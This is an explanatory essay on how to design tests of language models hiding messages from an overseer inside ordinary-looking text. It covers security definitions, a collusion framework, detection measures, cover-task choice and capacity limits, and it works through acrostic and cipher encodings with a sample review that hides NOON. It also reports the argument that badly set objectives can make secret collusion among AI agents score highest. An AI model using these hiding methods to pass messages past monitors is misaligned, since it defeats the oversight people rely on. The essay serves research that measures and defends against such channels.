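# Cover tasks in tests of hidden messages between language models

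## Why a hidden message must also do a job

A hidden-message test is an experiment on language models, the programs behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude. One model writes a text with a secret in it, a second model tries to get the secret out, and an overseer reads the same text and tries to catch them. Researchers run such tests because much of the supervision of AI systems consists of reading what the systems write, whether to users, to each other or to themselves while they work through a problem. That supervision is worth less if a model can put information into ordinary-looking prose where the supervisor cannot see it. The craft of doing so is steganography, which hides the fact that there is a secret at all. (Cryptography hides only what the secret is.)

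The cover task is the visible job that the text must also complete, such as answering a question, writing a review or summarising a document. Leaving it out makes the test easier to build, but the test then no longer measures what worried the supervisors.

### The prisoners and the warden

Gustavus Simmons, a cryptographer at Sandia National Laboratories, published the game in 1984 as the prisoners' problem. Two accomplices are held in widely separated cells, and the warden's agents carry every message between them. The warden expects them to plan an escape, so he passes on only messages that he can read and that look innocuous. He allows messages at all because he hopes to fool one of the prisoners with a forgery. The prisoners accept his terms and try to hide a second message inside the permitted one, using what Simmons called a subliminal channel. Later versions usually drop the forgery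 and have the warden put both prisoners in solitary confinement as soon as he spots a code.

Even in this story, the letter has to work as a real letter that a warden would agree to carry. The version for language models has the same three parties, with plainer names.

| Role | Receives | Has to produce |
|---|---|---|
| Encoder | the cover prompt, the payload, the encoding rule | one text that answers the prompt and carries the payload |
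| Decoder | that text and the encoding rule | its reading of the payload |
| Overseer | that text, the cover prompt and, in a good design, ordinary answers to the same prompt | a verdict, or a rating of how unusual the text looks |

The payload is the secret, the encoding rule is the agreed way to represent it in text, and the stegotext is the resulting text. Recovery means that the decoder's output matches the payload the encoder received. The overseer never sees the payload, and the designer decides how much the overseer knows about the encoding rule. Cryptographers usually assume, to be cautious, that the opponent knows the general method and lacks only a key.

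Suppose the cover prompt asks for a four-sentence review of a noodle restaurant, the payload is the word NOON, and the rule is that the first letters of the sentences spell the payload. The encoder might write:

> Noodles came quickly and tasted of ginger. Our waiter knew the menu by heart. Only the music bothered us, since it drowned out half the conversation. Next time we will ask for a table by the window.

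The size of this payload depends on how many possible messages it was chosen from. If the experimenter drew it at random from all 456,976 four-letter strings, the review carries 18.8 bits. If the two models had agreed beforehand on a list of sixteen words, the same review carries 4 bits.

### Taking the job away

Without the restaurant review, the encoder's only task is to get NOON past the overseer. It can send anything, such as QRRQ, which is NOON with each letter moved three places along the alphabet. Whether QRRQ is suspicious depends on what people ordinarily send over that channel. The test doesn't specify this, so an overseer asked to rate a message's oddness has no standard to judge by. The experimenter could instead ask the overseer to read the payload, but the test would then measure whether the encoder can apply a cipher that the overseer can't break. Passing it is evidence that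 a model can reliably follow a substitution rule, which a spreadsheet can also do, but tells us little about whether the model could get a hidden message past a person expecting a restaurant review.

A milder form of the same fault occurs when the experimenter requires proper prose but lets the encoder choose what kind. The encoder sees the payload first, so it can pick a genre that suits it, such as a nonsense poem or a list of invented names when the letters are awkward. This is harder to spot because the text looks normal for its genre.

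One reason to fix the visible job is to give the overseer something to compare with. The experimenter can give the same model the same prompt a few hundred times with nothing to hide, and the answers form the payload-free baseline. From it, the overseer can see how long the model's reviews usually run, how often they criticize the music, and how they tend to begin. Without the baseline, an overseer would mistake some of the model's habits for evidence of a code in a stegotext.

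The job also gives the message a reason to exist. In a story often retold by historians of information hiding, a censor changed "father is dead" in a telegram to "father is deceased", and the recipient replied, "is father dead or deceased?" The censor had not broken any code, but the reply exposed the hidden message because a grieving relative would have had no need to ask. Language models mostly write because a user or another program has asked them for something, so a text nobody requested attracts attention before anyone examines its wording. A test in which messages arrive for no reason therefore misrepresents the encoder's task, which may become too hard because every message is suspect, or too easy because the overseer is told to treat pointless strings as normal traffic.

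The last reason is that a cover task makes hiding a message harder. If the payload were TAXI instead, the third sentence of the review would have to begin with X. The encoder could write that xylophone music played all evening, but if the prompt included notes on the actual dinner and they mentioned no xylophone, the review would be false. The encoder would have to give up the letter, the facts, or the natural flow of the sentence. A model hiding messages in real use would face the same tradeoff, because whoever wanted the review would notice a bad one. A test without this tradeoff can make the encoder seem to have an ability it lacks.

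The false xylophone also shows the difference between two scores that are easy to confuse. Cover quality is how well the text does its visible job. The suspicion score is the overseer's rating of how unusual the text looks. A dull review with the wrong facts may not look suspicious at all, so a low suspicion score cannot replace a judgment of quality.

When the encoder has to do two tasks at once and fails, the experimenter can't tell which task caused the failure. A small model, for example, may write poor reviews even when it has no message to hide. To check for this, the experimenter can also run each task separately, with the cover prompt alone and then the payload alone under the same encoding rule. If the encoder succeeds at each task alone but fails when they are combined, it has failed at combining them, which is the ability the test is meant to measure.

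### Closeness to ordinary text

The comparison with ordinary answers has an exact form. Christian Cachin, also a cryptographer, gave it in an information-theoretic model of steganography whose journal version appeared in 2004. Let $P_C$ be the probability distribution of cover texts, meaning innocent ones, and $P_S$ the distribution of stegotexts. Cachin calls a scheme $\varepsilon$-secure against an overseer who only reads if

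$$D(P_C \,\|\, P_S) \;=\; \sum_x P_C(x)\,\log_2 \frac{P_C(x)}{P_S(x)} \;\le\; \varepsilon .$$

The quantity $D$ is the relative entropy between the two distributions. It is zero when they are identical, in which case the scheme is perfectly secure, and it has no upper limit. If every innocent answer is a review and every stegotext is a string like QRRQ, then $P_S(x)=0$ wherever $P_C(x)>0$ and the sum is infinite. The overseer can then recognize a stegotext from a single answer.

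For a case in between, imagine a model that opens its noodle reviews with "The" three times in four and with "Our" the fourth time. An encoder hides one bit in that choice, and zeros and ones are equally likely, so among stegotexts each opening turns up half the time. The relative entropy is

$$\tfrac34 \log_2 \frac{3/4}{1/2} + \tfrac14 \log_2 \frac{1/4}{1/2} \approx 0.19 \text{ bits.}$$

An overseer that flags every review beginning with "Our" catches half the stegotexts and wrongly flags a quarter of the innocent reviews. This is weak evidence about any single review, but it accumulates because the relative entropies of independent texts add up. For a fixed rate of false alarms, the lowest achievable miss rate in the long run halves with roughly every five more reviews the overseer reads. The encoder could go back to opening with "The" three times in four, but its choice of opening would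 then carry at most 0.81 bits instead of 1, which is a small example of how a cover task limits the payload.

All of this assumes that $P_C$ exists and that someone can access it, which is why the cover prompt is fixed. "Ordinary text" in general has no usable distribution, but ordinary answers by one named model to one prompt, at one setting for how randomly it picks words, do. The experimenter can sample from that distribution as often as the budget allows. These samples don't reveal the probability of each text, because nearly every four-sentence review is unique, so nobody can compute the sum above term by term. In practice, experimenters show an overseer texts of both kinds and count its correct guesses. Guessing better than chance shows that the distributions differ, but failing to do so shows at most that this overseer found no difference. Cryptographers have a similarly weaker definition,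 under which a scheme is secure if no overseer with a realistic amount of computing power can tell the two kinds of text apart.

Cachin's formula does not require the text to be useful. Suppose the cover prompt is "write forty random letters" and the model really does produce random ones. A well-encrypted payload also looks like random letters, so $D$ can be close to zero and the pair of models is secure by Cachin's standard. The overseer has a good baseline, but no one has a reason to send forty random letters, and the encoder has only encrypted the payload. A cover task therefore has to do more than supply a reference distribution. Its prompt must also ask for something that a person would want and could judge.

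### An early framework for language models

*Secret Collusion among AI Agents* (Motwani, Baranchuk and colleagues, 2024) applies the older theory to groups of language model agents that exchange messages over shared channels while a monitor watches. The monitor may be passive and only read the messages, or it may also see the agents' internal states. An active monitor can insert its own messages, as Simmons's forging warden does, or alter those states. The agents succeed if the payload $m$ and the receiver's estimate $\hat m$ have positive mutual information, $I(m;\hat m)>0$, and an adversary who reads the channel does not detect the transmission. Innocent traffic on the channel defines the covertext distribution, much as in Cachin's model.

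They also argue that agents might end up in this game without anyone planning it. An agent's objective can combine a main goal, such as increasing the value of an investment portfolio, with conditions on how it reaches that goal, such as not committing fraud. If colluding helps with the main goal, and agents lose points for breaking the conditions only when someone catches them, then secret collusion scores higher than honest work, which scores higher than open collusion. The argument doesn't assume that the agents intend to deceive, only that somebody specified their objective badly.

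Motwani and colleagues released evaluation software with the framework, called CASE, for testing single models, groups of models under monitoring, and scenarios modelled on real situations. They reported that steganographic ability rose with general capability and that GPT-4 was well ahead of the earlier models they tried. GPT-4 dates from 2023, so those results are now out of date. The definitions have lasted better, but requiring positive mutual information is a very weak condition, since any leak better than chance meets it. The definition also has no term for whether the visible message did what its reader wanted. It takes the covertext distribution as a given property of the channel.

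### Can anyone know what normal looks like?

The strongest objection to this approach concerns the covertext distribution itself. In *A Decision-Theoretic Formalisation of Steganography With Applications to LLM Monitoring*, Anwar, Piskorz and colleagues (2026) focus on the reasoning that a model writes out before it answers, which overseers read for signs of trouble. They argue that building a reference distribution of benign reasoning is circular, because it requires first identifying reasoning with nothing hidden in it, and nobody yet knows how to do that. A reference cannot be borrowed from elsewhere, because normal reasoning differs a good deal between models and between training methods. Asking an overseer what looks strange does not solve the problem either, since strange wording can be a harmless by-product of training and hidden content can look normal. They add that a scheme with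 $D=0$ defeats every statistical comparison even when the reference is known.

The circularity argument is weaker against a hidden-message test with a cover task. The experimenter supplies the payloads and can withhold them, so messages with and without payloads can be separated without any detection. This is only a partial answer. "Payload-free" means that the experimenter supplied no payload, and a model that had picked up a private code in training would use it in both groups, so the comparison would cancel it out. An overseer outside the laboratory may also lack a payload-free baseline, in which case a laboratory result that relied on one would overstate how well oversight works. The objection seems to me to hold in full for written reasoning, since no user asked for the reasoning and it has no separate visible job to constrain it.

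What Anwar and colleagues propose instead is to compare two readers. The Receiver knows the encoding rule. The Sentinel is a trusted model of similar ability that does not know it. The overseer sets both of them a question with a known answer and a way of scoring replies, for instance by accuracy. Each reader answers without the suspect text $Z$ and then with it. Write $I_{\text{rec}}$ for the Receiver's improvement and $I_{\text{sen}}$ for the Sentinel's. The steganographic gap, and a version scaled to a maximum of 1, are

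$$\Delta = I_{\text{rec}} - I_{\text{sen}}, \qquad \tilde\Delta = 1 - \frac{I_{\text{sen}}}{I_{\text{rec}}} .$$

The noodle review fits this measure easily if the question is which of the sixteen agreed words the text contains. Guessing succeeds 6.25% of the time. Suppose that, with the reviews, the decoder is right 90% of the time and a Sentinel 20%. Their improvements over guessing are 83.75 and 13.75 percentage points, so the gap is 70 points and the scaled gap is about 0.84. This calculation needs no reference distribution. The measure also depends on how much the hidden content helps answer the chosen question, whereas Cachin's depends on how far the text departs from normal. One decisive bit can therefore produce a large gap, while a long but irrelevant payload can produce almost none.

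The drawback is that the result now depends on the Sentinel and the question. The definition compares the best that each reader could do, but in practice experimenters prompt the models and use whatever performance they get. The text looks more steganographic than it is if the Sentinel underperforms, and the gap is near zero whatever the text contains if the overseer asks the wrong question. Choosing the question is easier in hidden-message tests, because the experimenter knows the payload and can always ask for it.

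The scaled gap, however, does not measure whether the text does its visible job. In one experiment, Anwar and colleagues took a model's worked answers to maths and general-knowledge questions and enciphered a growing share of the words with Rot13, which moves each letter thirteen places along the alphabet. The Receiver saw the original and the Sentinel saw the enciphered copy. The scaled gap was 0 with nothing enciphered and reached its maximum of 1 with every word enciphered. This is a sound check that the measure rises with the strength of the encoding, and they present it only as that. But the text with the top score is obviously gibberish and would fail any cover task. QRRQ would also score highly on this measure, as long as the Sentinel could not read the cipher.

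The measure can also miss problems that matter to someone who cares about the cover task. In another experiment, they trained a model to summarise loan applications in a negative tone for English applicants and a positive tone for Welsh ones, with a penalty for naming the nationality. The untrained Sentinel predicted the loan decision from these summaries as well as the trained model did, at about 88% accuracy, so there was no positive gap. By their definition this is not steganography, because any capable reader can use the tone. That definition is reasonable, but a loan officer who asked for a fair summary would get a slanted one, and a comparison with summaries from an untrained model would probably show the slant.

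Worse, a badly done job can raise the gap. Anwar and colleagues also planted six known encodings in loan summaries and found gaps of 27 to 52 percentage points. The largest gap arose partly because those summaries were long and hedged, while the Sentinel had learned from short bullet lists. When the Sentinel first rewrote each summary in its own style, its accuracy rose from 47.8% to 65.2%. The second-largest gap, 48 points, came from an encoding under which some summaries included risk categories, such as credit history and collateral, that were not in the application. These invented categories misled the Sentinel, but the Receiver had learned to disregard them. Anwar and colleagues count this effect as a real part of the gap, which is correct under their definition. But anyone who had checked those summaries against the applications would have rejected them as summaries.

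## Choosing the cover task

Some cover tasks constrain an encoder much more than others. Almost any four lines will do for a birthday poem, but only "Lima" correctly names the capital of Peru. Failing to hide a phrase in that one word doesn't show that an encoder is bad at hiding messages. The designer needs a task between these extremes, and has to decide how strictly to enforce it.

### Five kinds of job

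An encoder can only use the choices that a task leaves open. These can be choices of wording, such as whether a sentence begins with "Our waiter" or "The waiter", or choices of content, such as which side to take on remote work. The difference matters if the overseer plans to reword each text before the decoder sees it. Motwani and colleagues point out that rewording changes the phrasing but not the choice of content.

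Longer answers contain more choices in which to hide a message. If the prompt doesn't set a length, a comparison between models partly measures how long their answers usually are. An encoder short of room may also write more than usual, which an overseer can detect by counting sentences. It helps to set the same length in the prompts for stegotexts and for the payload-free baseline. For conversations, *Feedback Coding Enables Inference-Time Covert Agentic Communication* (Guo, Vithana and colleagues, 2026) found that hidden messages got through reliably only when the exchange was long and varied enough for the size of the payload.

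Cover tasks are easier to check when they have a correct answer. A program can mark the final answer to a maths problem against an answer key, but because that answer is fixed, the encoder has to hide its message in the working. The program doesn't check the working, so a solution written in stilted, wandering prose can still get full marks. An opinion question has no correct answer, so the experimenter needs judges to assess the whole response. It also gives the encoder more freedom. If the first letters of sentences spell out the message, for example, an encoder that can't find a sentence starting with the right letter can argue the other side. Summaries fall between the two. The source document fixes the facts, so invented ones count as errors, but the encoder still chooses which facts to leave out.

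(Maths problems also turn up in these experiments in another role. Karpov (2026), in *NEST*, had models work on maths in secret while they answered opinion questions in the open, so there the maths is the hidden work and the opinion question is the cover task.)

| Cover task | Freedom | Length | Correct answer | Who sets the particulars | Keeping payload and task independent |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
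| Open question | wide, in content and wording | the model's habit, unless the prompt sets it | none | whoever wrote the question | easy with a large pool of questions |
| Review | wide, much narrower once the prompt supplies notes | easy to set | for the facts in the notes only | the encoder, unless the prompt supplies notes | easy, if nobody picks payloads to suit the product |
| Summary | facts fixed, selection and wording free | easy to set, limited by the source | for each fact, though not for the selection | the author of the source document | easy, but the source may contain the payload in plain words |
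| Maths problem | none in the result, some in the working | depends on the number of steps | yes | whoever wrote the problem | easy, except that a numerical payload may coincide with a number in the solution |
| Conversation | wide, but each turn has to fit the last | grows with every turn | rarely | both speakers, after the opening | hard, since the encoder can steer the talk towards the payload |

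A summary of a supplied document is one of the best cover tasks for a first test, because judges can check it against the document and the encoder still has some freedom in wording. An open question is easier to set up and easier for the encoder. This makes it useful for finding failures, since an encoder that can't hide a phrase in an answer about remote work is unlikely to hide one in a proof. A success on an open question is weaker evidence of the encoder's ability until the encoder repeats it on a more constrained task.

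Conversations are the most awkward cover task to run. After the opening message, each speaker's message is the prompt for the other's reply, so a stegotext in the second turn changes the third. From then on, the conversation may be about something different from the payload-free version. The experimenter can still compare whole conversations that start from the same opening, but not individual turns.

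### Who picks the task and the payload

An encoder that can choose its own cover task will choose one that is convenient for hiding a message, and so will anyone helping it. Motwani and colleagues describe a case in which a model's hidden content could pass as innocuous once the user suggested a safe topic, such as the weather.

The experimenter can also bias the choice of prompts, since someone who has spent a week getting an encoding rule to work knows which prompts suit it. Drawing prompts at random from a list that other people compiled for another purpose prevents this. But if the list is public, the models may have been trained on it, perhaps with good answers attached, and it is hard to say which way that would shift the comparison between texts with and without a payload.

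A stricter test would let the overseer choose the cover task. The overseer could then pick prompts whose ordinary answers hardly vary, which leaves the encoder little room to hide a message. Few real overseers can do this, because users decide what to ask, so the test is better for finding an encoder's limits than for estimating what it could do in normal use.

The payload needs a random draw of its own, separate from the draw of the task. The decoder usually sees the cover prompt, and if the prompt gives a clue to the payload, the decoder can use the clue without reading anything hidden. Write $M$ for the payload, $Q$ for the cover prompt, and $H$ for uncertainty in bits. Before the decoder reads the text, its uncertainty about the payload is

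$$H(M \mid Q) = H(M) - I(M;Q),$$

where $I(M;Q)$ is the information that the prompt gives about the payload. Independent draws make this term zero. Take the list of sixteen agreed words from the noodle review, and suppose that eight of them concern food and the experimenter uses only those eight with restaurant prompts. The decoder then starts with 3 bits of uncertainty instead of 4, and a blind guess is right 12.5% of the time instead of 6.25%. There is a cruder problem too. If the payload is NOON and the review is of a lunch, an honest review might well contain the word "noon".

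Independent payloads may be unrealistic, since an agent with something to hide would probably hide something related to the task, such as a stock tip in an investment note. That is a fair reason to add a condition with related payloads, but the experimenter then has to measure how well the decoder guesses from the prompt alone and count only the improvement over that score. With independent draws, the prompt cannot raise the decoder's score above blind guessing.

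### A ladder of requirements

The same prompt can support a very weak or very strong test, depending on what the experimenter requires of the answer. The table lists five levels of strictness, using the restaurant review as the cover task.

| Rung | Requirement | What can pass | What a success shows |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | no task | QRRQ | the two models can apply an encoding rule and undo it |
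| 2 | on topic | "Noodles. Open. Overcooked. Nice." | the encoder can apply the rule using words from a given subject |
| 3 | looks normal | a fluent review that praises a xylophone nobody played | this overseer did not find the text odd |
| 4 | as good an answer as the payload-free baseline | a review that is true to the diner's notes and that judges rate about as highly as ordinary ones | the encoder can hide this payload at little or no cost to the person who wanted the review |
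| 5 | indistinguishable from the baseline | a large batch of reviews, never a single one | this overseer, with ordinary reviews to compare, could not tell which ones carried a payload |

Oversight mostly becomes a concern at rung three, because a supervisor has reason to stop a text that looks strange. Rung four adds the user, who may mind the xylophone even if no supervisor does. To use this rung, the designer has to set a quality margin in advance, which is how much worse an answer may be and still count as equally good. Without a margin, any small drop in the ratings can pass as "about as good".

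Text that meets one rung doesn't always meet the rungs below it. A review can be accurate and useful but full of odd phrasing, so researchers who claim rung four should also check rung three. Stegotexts that meet rung five do meet the lower rungs, but only as well as the baseline does. If a model writes poor reviews when it has nothing to hide, its stegotexts can be equally poor and still meet rung five.

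Rung five is also easy to claim with too little evidence. Suppose an overseer classifies a hundred texts, half of them stegotexts, and gets fifty right. That matches chance, but the 95% confidence interval for its true accuracy runs from about 40% to 60%, and 60% could be enough to expose a channel that carries hundreds of reviews. Anyone claiming indistinguishability therefore needs to state an upper limit on the overseer's accuracy and test enough texts to show that its accuracy is below that limit.

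### The protocol of Tailor and colleagues

Tailor, Pan and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond End-to-End Recovery*, set out to separate encoder failures from decoder failures, and they describe their protocol in enough detail to place it on the ladder. Their cover prompts come from HH-RLHF, a public dataset that the AI company Anthropic released in 2022 for training assistants to be helpful and harmless. They took the user prompts from the test part of its basic helpfulness set, which has 1,137 examples by their count. The payloads are short phrases, such as "serene lakes" and "crops in pots", from a list that another research group had used. The list has 1,263 entries but only 412 different phrases, so a payload drawn from it carries at most 8.7 bits.

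The encoder receives the prompt, the phrase and one of six encoding rules. It reasons in private, then marks off a final answer, which is the only part of its output that the others receive. The decoder receives the answer, the prompt and the rule. It doesn't have the list of phrases, but it knows that the payload is a phrase of one to four words and at most 20 characters. A monitor, in the overseer's role, receives only the answer and the prompt. A checking program that knows the phrase also searches the text for it. Three models (Claude-Haiku-4.5, GPT-5.4-mini and Gemini-3.5-Flash) each wrote 400 answers under each rule, for a total of 7,200 texts.

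The prompts come at random from somebody else's list and the phrases come from a separate random draw, both of which are good practice. Independent draws also allow a simple control, which is to give the checking program the wrong phrase and see whether it finds that one too. Tailor and colleagues did this with 1,500 texts and six of their search procedures, and got no matches. If the phrases had been chosen to suit the topics, a swapped phrase would have fitted its new text worse than the real one did, making the comparison less fair.

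The encoder is instructed to write an answer that will "look like a normal response to the task prompt" to an outside monitor, which is rung three. The monitor's instructions fit the same rung, because it is told to concentrate on unusual or suspicious elements rather than on general quality or correctness. A well-written review that falsely mentions a xylophone would meet that standard.

However, the protocol calls for rung three without enforcing it. The monitor's ratings are part of a supplementary analysis, and the main counts include answers regardless of their rating. An answer containing a visible string of Base64 (a standard code that turns data into letters, digits and a few symbols) counts as a recovery if the decoder reads it correctly. So does an answer, apparently about the history of a sports league, that ends "with few bad weeks from work stops now". The main counts therefore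 support claims at rung one or two. They are enough to tell encoding failures from decoding failures, but quoting them as rates of successful hiding claims a higher rung than the test enforced. Karpov's reasoning experiments do enforce rung three, because a text counts as a success only if a monitor fails to flag it.

In a larger supplementary run of the study, the monitor tended to rate stegotexts produced under some rules as less suspicious than ordinary answers. Those texts easily pass rung three but fail rung five, because an overseer could distinguish them from ordinary answers better than chance by flagging texts that look unusually normal.

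### When the payload needs more room than the answer

Two of the six rules spell the phrase with the first letters of sentences. One uses every sentence. The other uses every other sentence, starting with the first, so a phrase of $L$ letters needs at least

$$L + (L-1) = 2L - 1$$

sentences: one for each letter and a free one between each pair. NOON fitted a four-sentence review exactly under the every-sentence rule, but now needs seven. "Serene lakes", with eleven letters, needs 21. A phrase that used its full allowance of 20 characters on letters would need 39, which is a lot of travel advice.

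The prompts did not ask for answers of that length, and the models handled the conflict very differently. Each row of the table covers 400 answers under the every-other-sentence rule.

| Model | Too few sentences | Enough sentences, wrong letters | Every letter in place |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4-mini | 337 | 46 | 17 |
| Claude-Haiku-4.5 | 90 | 48 | 262 |
| Gemini-3.5-Flash | 28 | 34 | 338 |

Most of GPT-5.4-mini's failures in these figures came from answers that were too short to hold the message. The model also had trouble with the letters, which were right in just 17 of its 63 long-enough answers, against 262 of 310 for Claude-Haiku-4.5. A single failure rate for the rule would mix up these two shortcomings. GPT-5.4-mini did much better under the every-sentence rule, which needs about half as many sentences, putting every letter in place in 210 of 400 answers.

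It is also unclear whether the other models did better at both carrying the payload and giving a normal answer. Somebody who asks a short question may prefer GPT-5.4-mini's short answer to one that runs to 39 sentences for no visible reason. Gemini-3.5-Flash wrote enough sentences nearly every time, but this protocol doesn't test whether its answers suffered for it, which belongs to rung four. An encoder that sacrifices the payload to keep the answer normal therefore scores worse here than one that sacrifices a normal answer to keep the payload.

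A designer can predict this collision by collecting the payload-free answers first and counting their sentences to see which phrases will fit. Under the every-other-sentence rule, an answer of $n$ sentences holds at most $(n+1)/2$ letters, rounded down, so a model that usually writes ten sentences has room for five letters. If too few phrases fit, the designer can shorten them or ask for longer answers, as long as the baseline gets the same request. Discarding the short answers afterwards is a poor remedy, because it keeps only the prompts on which the encoder happened to write long answers, and these are probably not typical. The same problem arises under other rules. In Karpov's test of encoding alone, each hidden digit takes a sentence, so the longest payload requires fifty sentences on a question such as whether to drink coffee before or after breakfast.

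### The same tasks in every condition

A test usually compares several conditions, such as different encoding rules, or the presence and absence of a payload. Cover prompts differ a great deal in how much freedom they give an encoder, so if the conditions use different prompts, the prompts can cause a difference in results. Using the same prompts in every condition rules this out.

Tailor and colleagues drew their prompts separately for each rule. The hundredth text under one rule can therefore answer a different question from the hundredth text under another, and they warn against matching texts by number. GPT-5.4-mini's fall from 210 complete placements to 17 is far too large to come from an unlucky draw of prompts, but Claude-Haiku-4.5's results are harder to explain. It got every letter in place in 221 answers under the every-sentence rule and in 262 under the every-other-sentence rule,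 although the latter needs nearly twice as many sentences. Perhaps the free sentences in between make it easier to write naturally, or perhaps the second set of prompts was easier. If both rules used the same prompts, one could look for the reason in the prompts where the results differ.

Separate draws also cost precision. Suppose judges score answers from 0 to 10, the scores within each condition have a standard deviation of 2, and the difference between two answers to the same prompt has a standard deviation of only 1, because most of the variation comes from the prompts. With 400 separately drawn prompts per condition, the standard error of the difference between two conditions is

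$$\sqrt{\frac{2^2}{400} + \frac{2^2}{400}} \approx 0.14 .$$

If both conditions use the same 400 prompts, the standard error of the difference between them is $1/\sqrt{400} = 0.05$. A true loss of 0.2 points would be easy to detect in this matched test but hard to distinguish from noise if each condition used separately drawn prompts. With separate draws, the experimenter would need 3,200 answers per condition to reach the same precision.

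Selection is a worse problem than noise of this kind because it doesn't shrink as the test grows. Tailor and colleagues compared two groups of Gemini-3.5-Flash's answers that carried their phrases in different patterns, and the monitor picked out one group far more readily than the other. The prompts may have contributed to this difference, because the checking program grouped answers by the pattern it found in them, and some prompts may favour one pattern over the other. The researchers say that the comparison cannot isolate the effect of the pattern, since the groups differ in their prompts and in the ordinary answers used for reference. The groups held 152 and 161 texts, but only 48 and 49 different prompts. Answers to the same prompt are not independent evidence, so the error estimates treat them as a block.

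The baseline answers should also come from the same prompts as the stegotexts. In their main analysis of suspicion, Tailor and colleagues compared stegotexts with ordinary answers by the same model to the same prompts. In the larger run, with six models, eight rules and 19,200 texts, they pooled each model's ordinary answers without pairing them by prompt. A prompt that draws strange answers from every model then adds noise that pairing would have cancelled out. Using the same prompts for every rule also reduces the number of baseline answers needed. With one set of 400 prompts, 400 payload-free answers per model serve as the baseline for all six rules, while six separate sets need up to 2,400.

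What to match across conditions depends on the claim being tested. Karpov pairs conditions by the hidden problem rather than the cover question. This suits a study of whether hidden reasoning helps a model solve problems, especially since most of Karpov's baselines have no cover question. A study of how hiding a payload affects the visible answer needs to use the same cover prompt in the conditions it compares.

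A designer can draw payloads and tasks independently and still match them across conditions. The designer draws 400 prompts and, separately, 400 payloads, pairs them in the order drawn, and uses the same 400 pairs under every rule. If a payload is too long for its prompt under any rule, the designer must remove that pair from all conditions before any encoder starts writing.

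## How much room a task leaves for a payload

Counting sentences shows whether a phrase fits under one encoding rule. Another rule might fit the same phrase into half the space, so the count can't show how much room the task itself leaves. That room has an upper limit that holds for every rule.

### Counting the acceptable answers

Suppose the experimenter draws the payload from a list of $R$ possibilities, and a text counts only if it is an acceptable answer to the cover prompt. If two payloads lead to the same text, the decoder can't tell which one the encoder meant. Each payload therefore needs at least one acceptable answer to itself. With $N$ acceptable answers that the decoder can tell apart, $R$ cannot exceed $N$, so the payload in bits obeys

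$$\log_2 R \;\le\; \log_2 N .$$

For a multiple-choice question that requires the single correct letter, $N=1$ and the limit is 0 bits, however capable the encoder is. A review might instead have 40 places where either of two wordings would do equally well, such as "Our waiter" or "The waiter". If no choice affects another, $N=2^{40}$ and the limit is 40 bits, enough for two random four-letter strings like NOON.

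The maximum payload depends on which answers the marker accepts. If the correct letter is B and the marker also accepts "(B)", "B." and "Answer: B", a multiple-choice question has four acceptable answers and can carry 2 bits.

Harmsen and Pearlman (2008), in *Capacity of Steganographic Channels*, proved the long-run version of this limit. If sequences arrive unaltered, the capacity per symbol is the logarithm of the number of sequences the detector accepts, divided by the sequence length, as that length grows. Capacity depends on both the channel and the detector, so changing the overseer changes the capacity even if the cover task stays the same. Harmsen and Pearlman also assume that the encoder knows exactly what the detector accepts, which they describe as the worst case. A model will do less well if it has to guess the judge's standards.

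They also show that adding a second detector never raises capacity. In a hidden-message test, a text may have to satisfy both the overseer and a judge of cover quality, and $N$ then counts only the texts that satisfy both. Because the limit depends on the logarithm of $N$, even a strict judge reduces it only modestly. A judge who rejects 99 in every 100 of the trillion reviews removes only 6.6 of the 40 bits. The limit is an upper bound for any encoder, and a given model may fall short of it because it may be unable to find the right review among the remaining ten billion or so.

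The decoder must be able to tell the answers apart, which matters when an overseer rewords each text before passing it on. If 34 of the review's 40 choices concern wording and 6 concern content, thorough rewording leaves at most 6 bits. Huo and Xiang (2026), in *An Information-Theoretic Analysis of Information Hiding in Semantic Communication*, develop a general theory for a receiver that reads only meanings. They group symbols with the same meaning into one class and set separate limits on changes to wording and to meaning. They find that this grouping cannot raise the capacity unless working with meanings also gives the encoder extra tolerance. Their examples are binary, ternary and Gaussian signals, for which the classes are easy to define, whereas people would disagree about which restaurant reviews mean the same thing.

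### When the answers must also match the baseline

Counting gives a rare answer the same weight as a common one, but an overseer who has seen the payload-free baseline will notice if rare answers start turning up often. Suppose the test therefore requires stegotexts to follow exactly the same distribution as the baseline answers, which is Cachin's perfectly secure case. Write $M$ for the payload, $X$ for the stegotext and $K$ for any secret key that the encoder and decoder share, and let the experimenter draw the payload independently of the key. If the decoder always recovers the payload, then

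$$H(M) \;=\; I(M;X \mid K) \;\le\; H(X \mid K) \;\le\; H(X) .$$

The equality holds because the text and the key together leave no uncertainty about the payload. The first inequality holds because a text can't convey more information than it contains, and the second because knowing the key can't increase uncertainty about the text. Since $X$ follows the baseline distribution, $H(X)$ is the entropy of the baseline answers. Wang and Moulin show in *Perfectly Secure Steganography* that encoders can approach this limit in long sequences of independent symbols if the overseer only reads and nothing else restricts the text.

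The entropy equals $\log_2 N$ only when all $N$ answers are equally likely. If the model chooses one of the two wordings three times in four at each of the review's 40 places, as it did with "The" and "Our", the limit falls from 40 bits to about 32. Stronger preferences lower it much further. If a prompt has 1,024 acceptable answers, and the model gives one of them 90% of the time and the others equally often, counting the answers gives a limit of 10 bits, but the entropy is only about 1.5 bits.

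Even those 1.5 bits are an average over many texts. A single answer to that prompt can't reliably carry one bit and still match the baseline. The common answer has to appear 90% of the time, and with a given key the decoder always reads it the same way, say as 0. The payload is 0 only half the time, so in at least 40% of trials the common answer appears when the payload is 1, and the decoder is right at most 60% of the time. This limit matters for hidden-message tests because they usually send one payload in one fairly short text. Most capacity formulas describe long sequences, but *One-Shot Information Hiding and Compound Wiretap Channels* (2026) starts from a single transmission and recovers an older long-run formula as a special case.

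### Trading quality for bits

A test with a quality margin allows the encoder to write slightly worse than the baseline. To see what that buys, take a toy text with 100 positions. At each one the encoder can use a preferred word or a slightly worse one, and at most a fraction $D$ of the words may be the worse kind. The number of permitted texts is

$$N = \sum_{i=0}^{100D} \binom{100}{i}, \qquad \log_2 N \approx 100\,h(D),$$

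where $h(D) = -D\log_2 D-(1-D)\log_2(1-D)$ is the binary entropy, the uncertainty of a coin that lands heads with probability $D$. The approximation holds for $D$ up to one half and improves with length.

| Worse words allowed | $D$ | Exact limit (bits) | $100\,h(D)$ (bits) | Bits added by the last word allowed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | none |
| 1 | 0.01 | 6.7 | 8.1 | 6.7 |
| 5 | 0.05 | 26.2 | 28.6 | 4.3 |
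| 11 | 0.11 | 47.2 | 50.0 | 3.1 |
| 50 | 0.50 | 99.1 | 100 | 0.2 |

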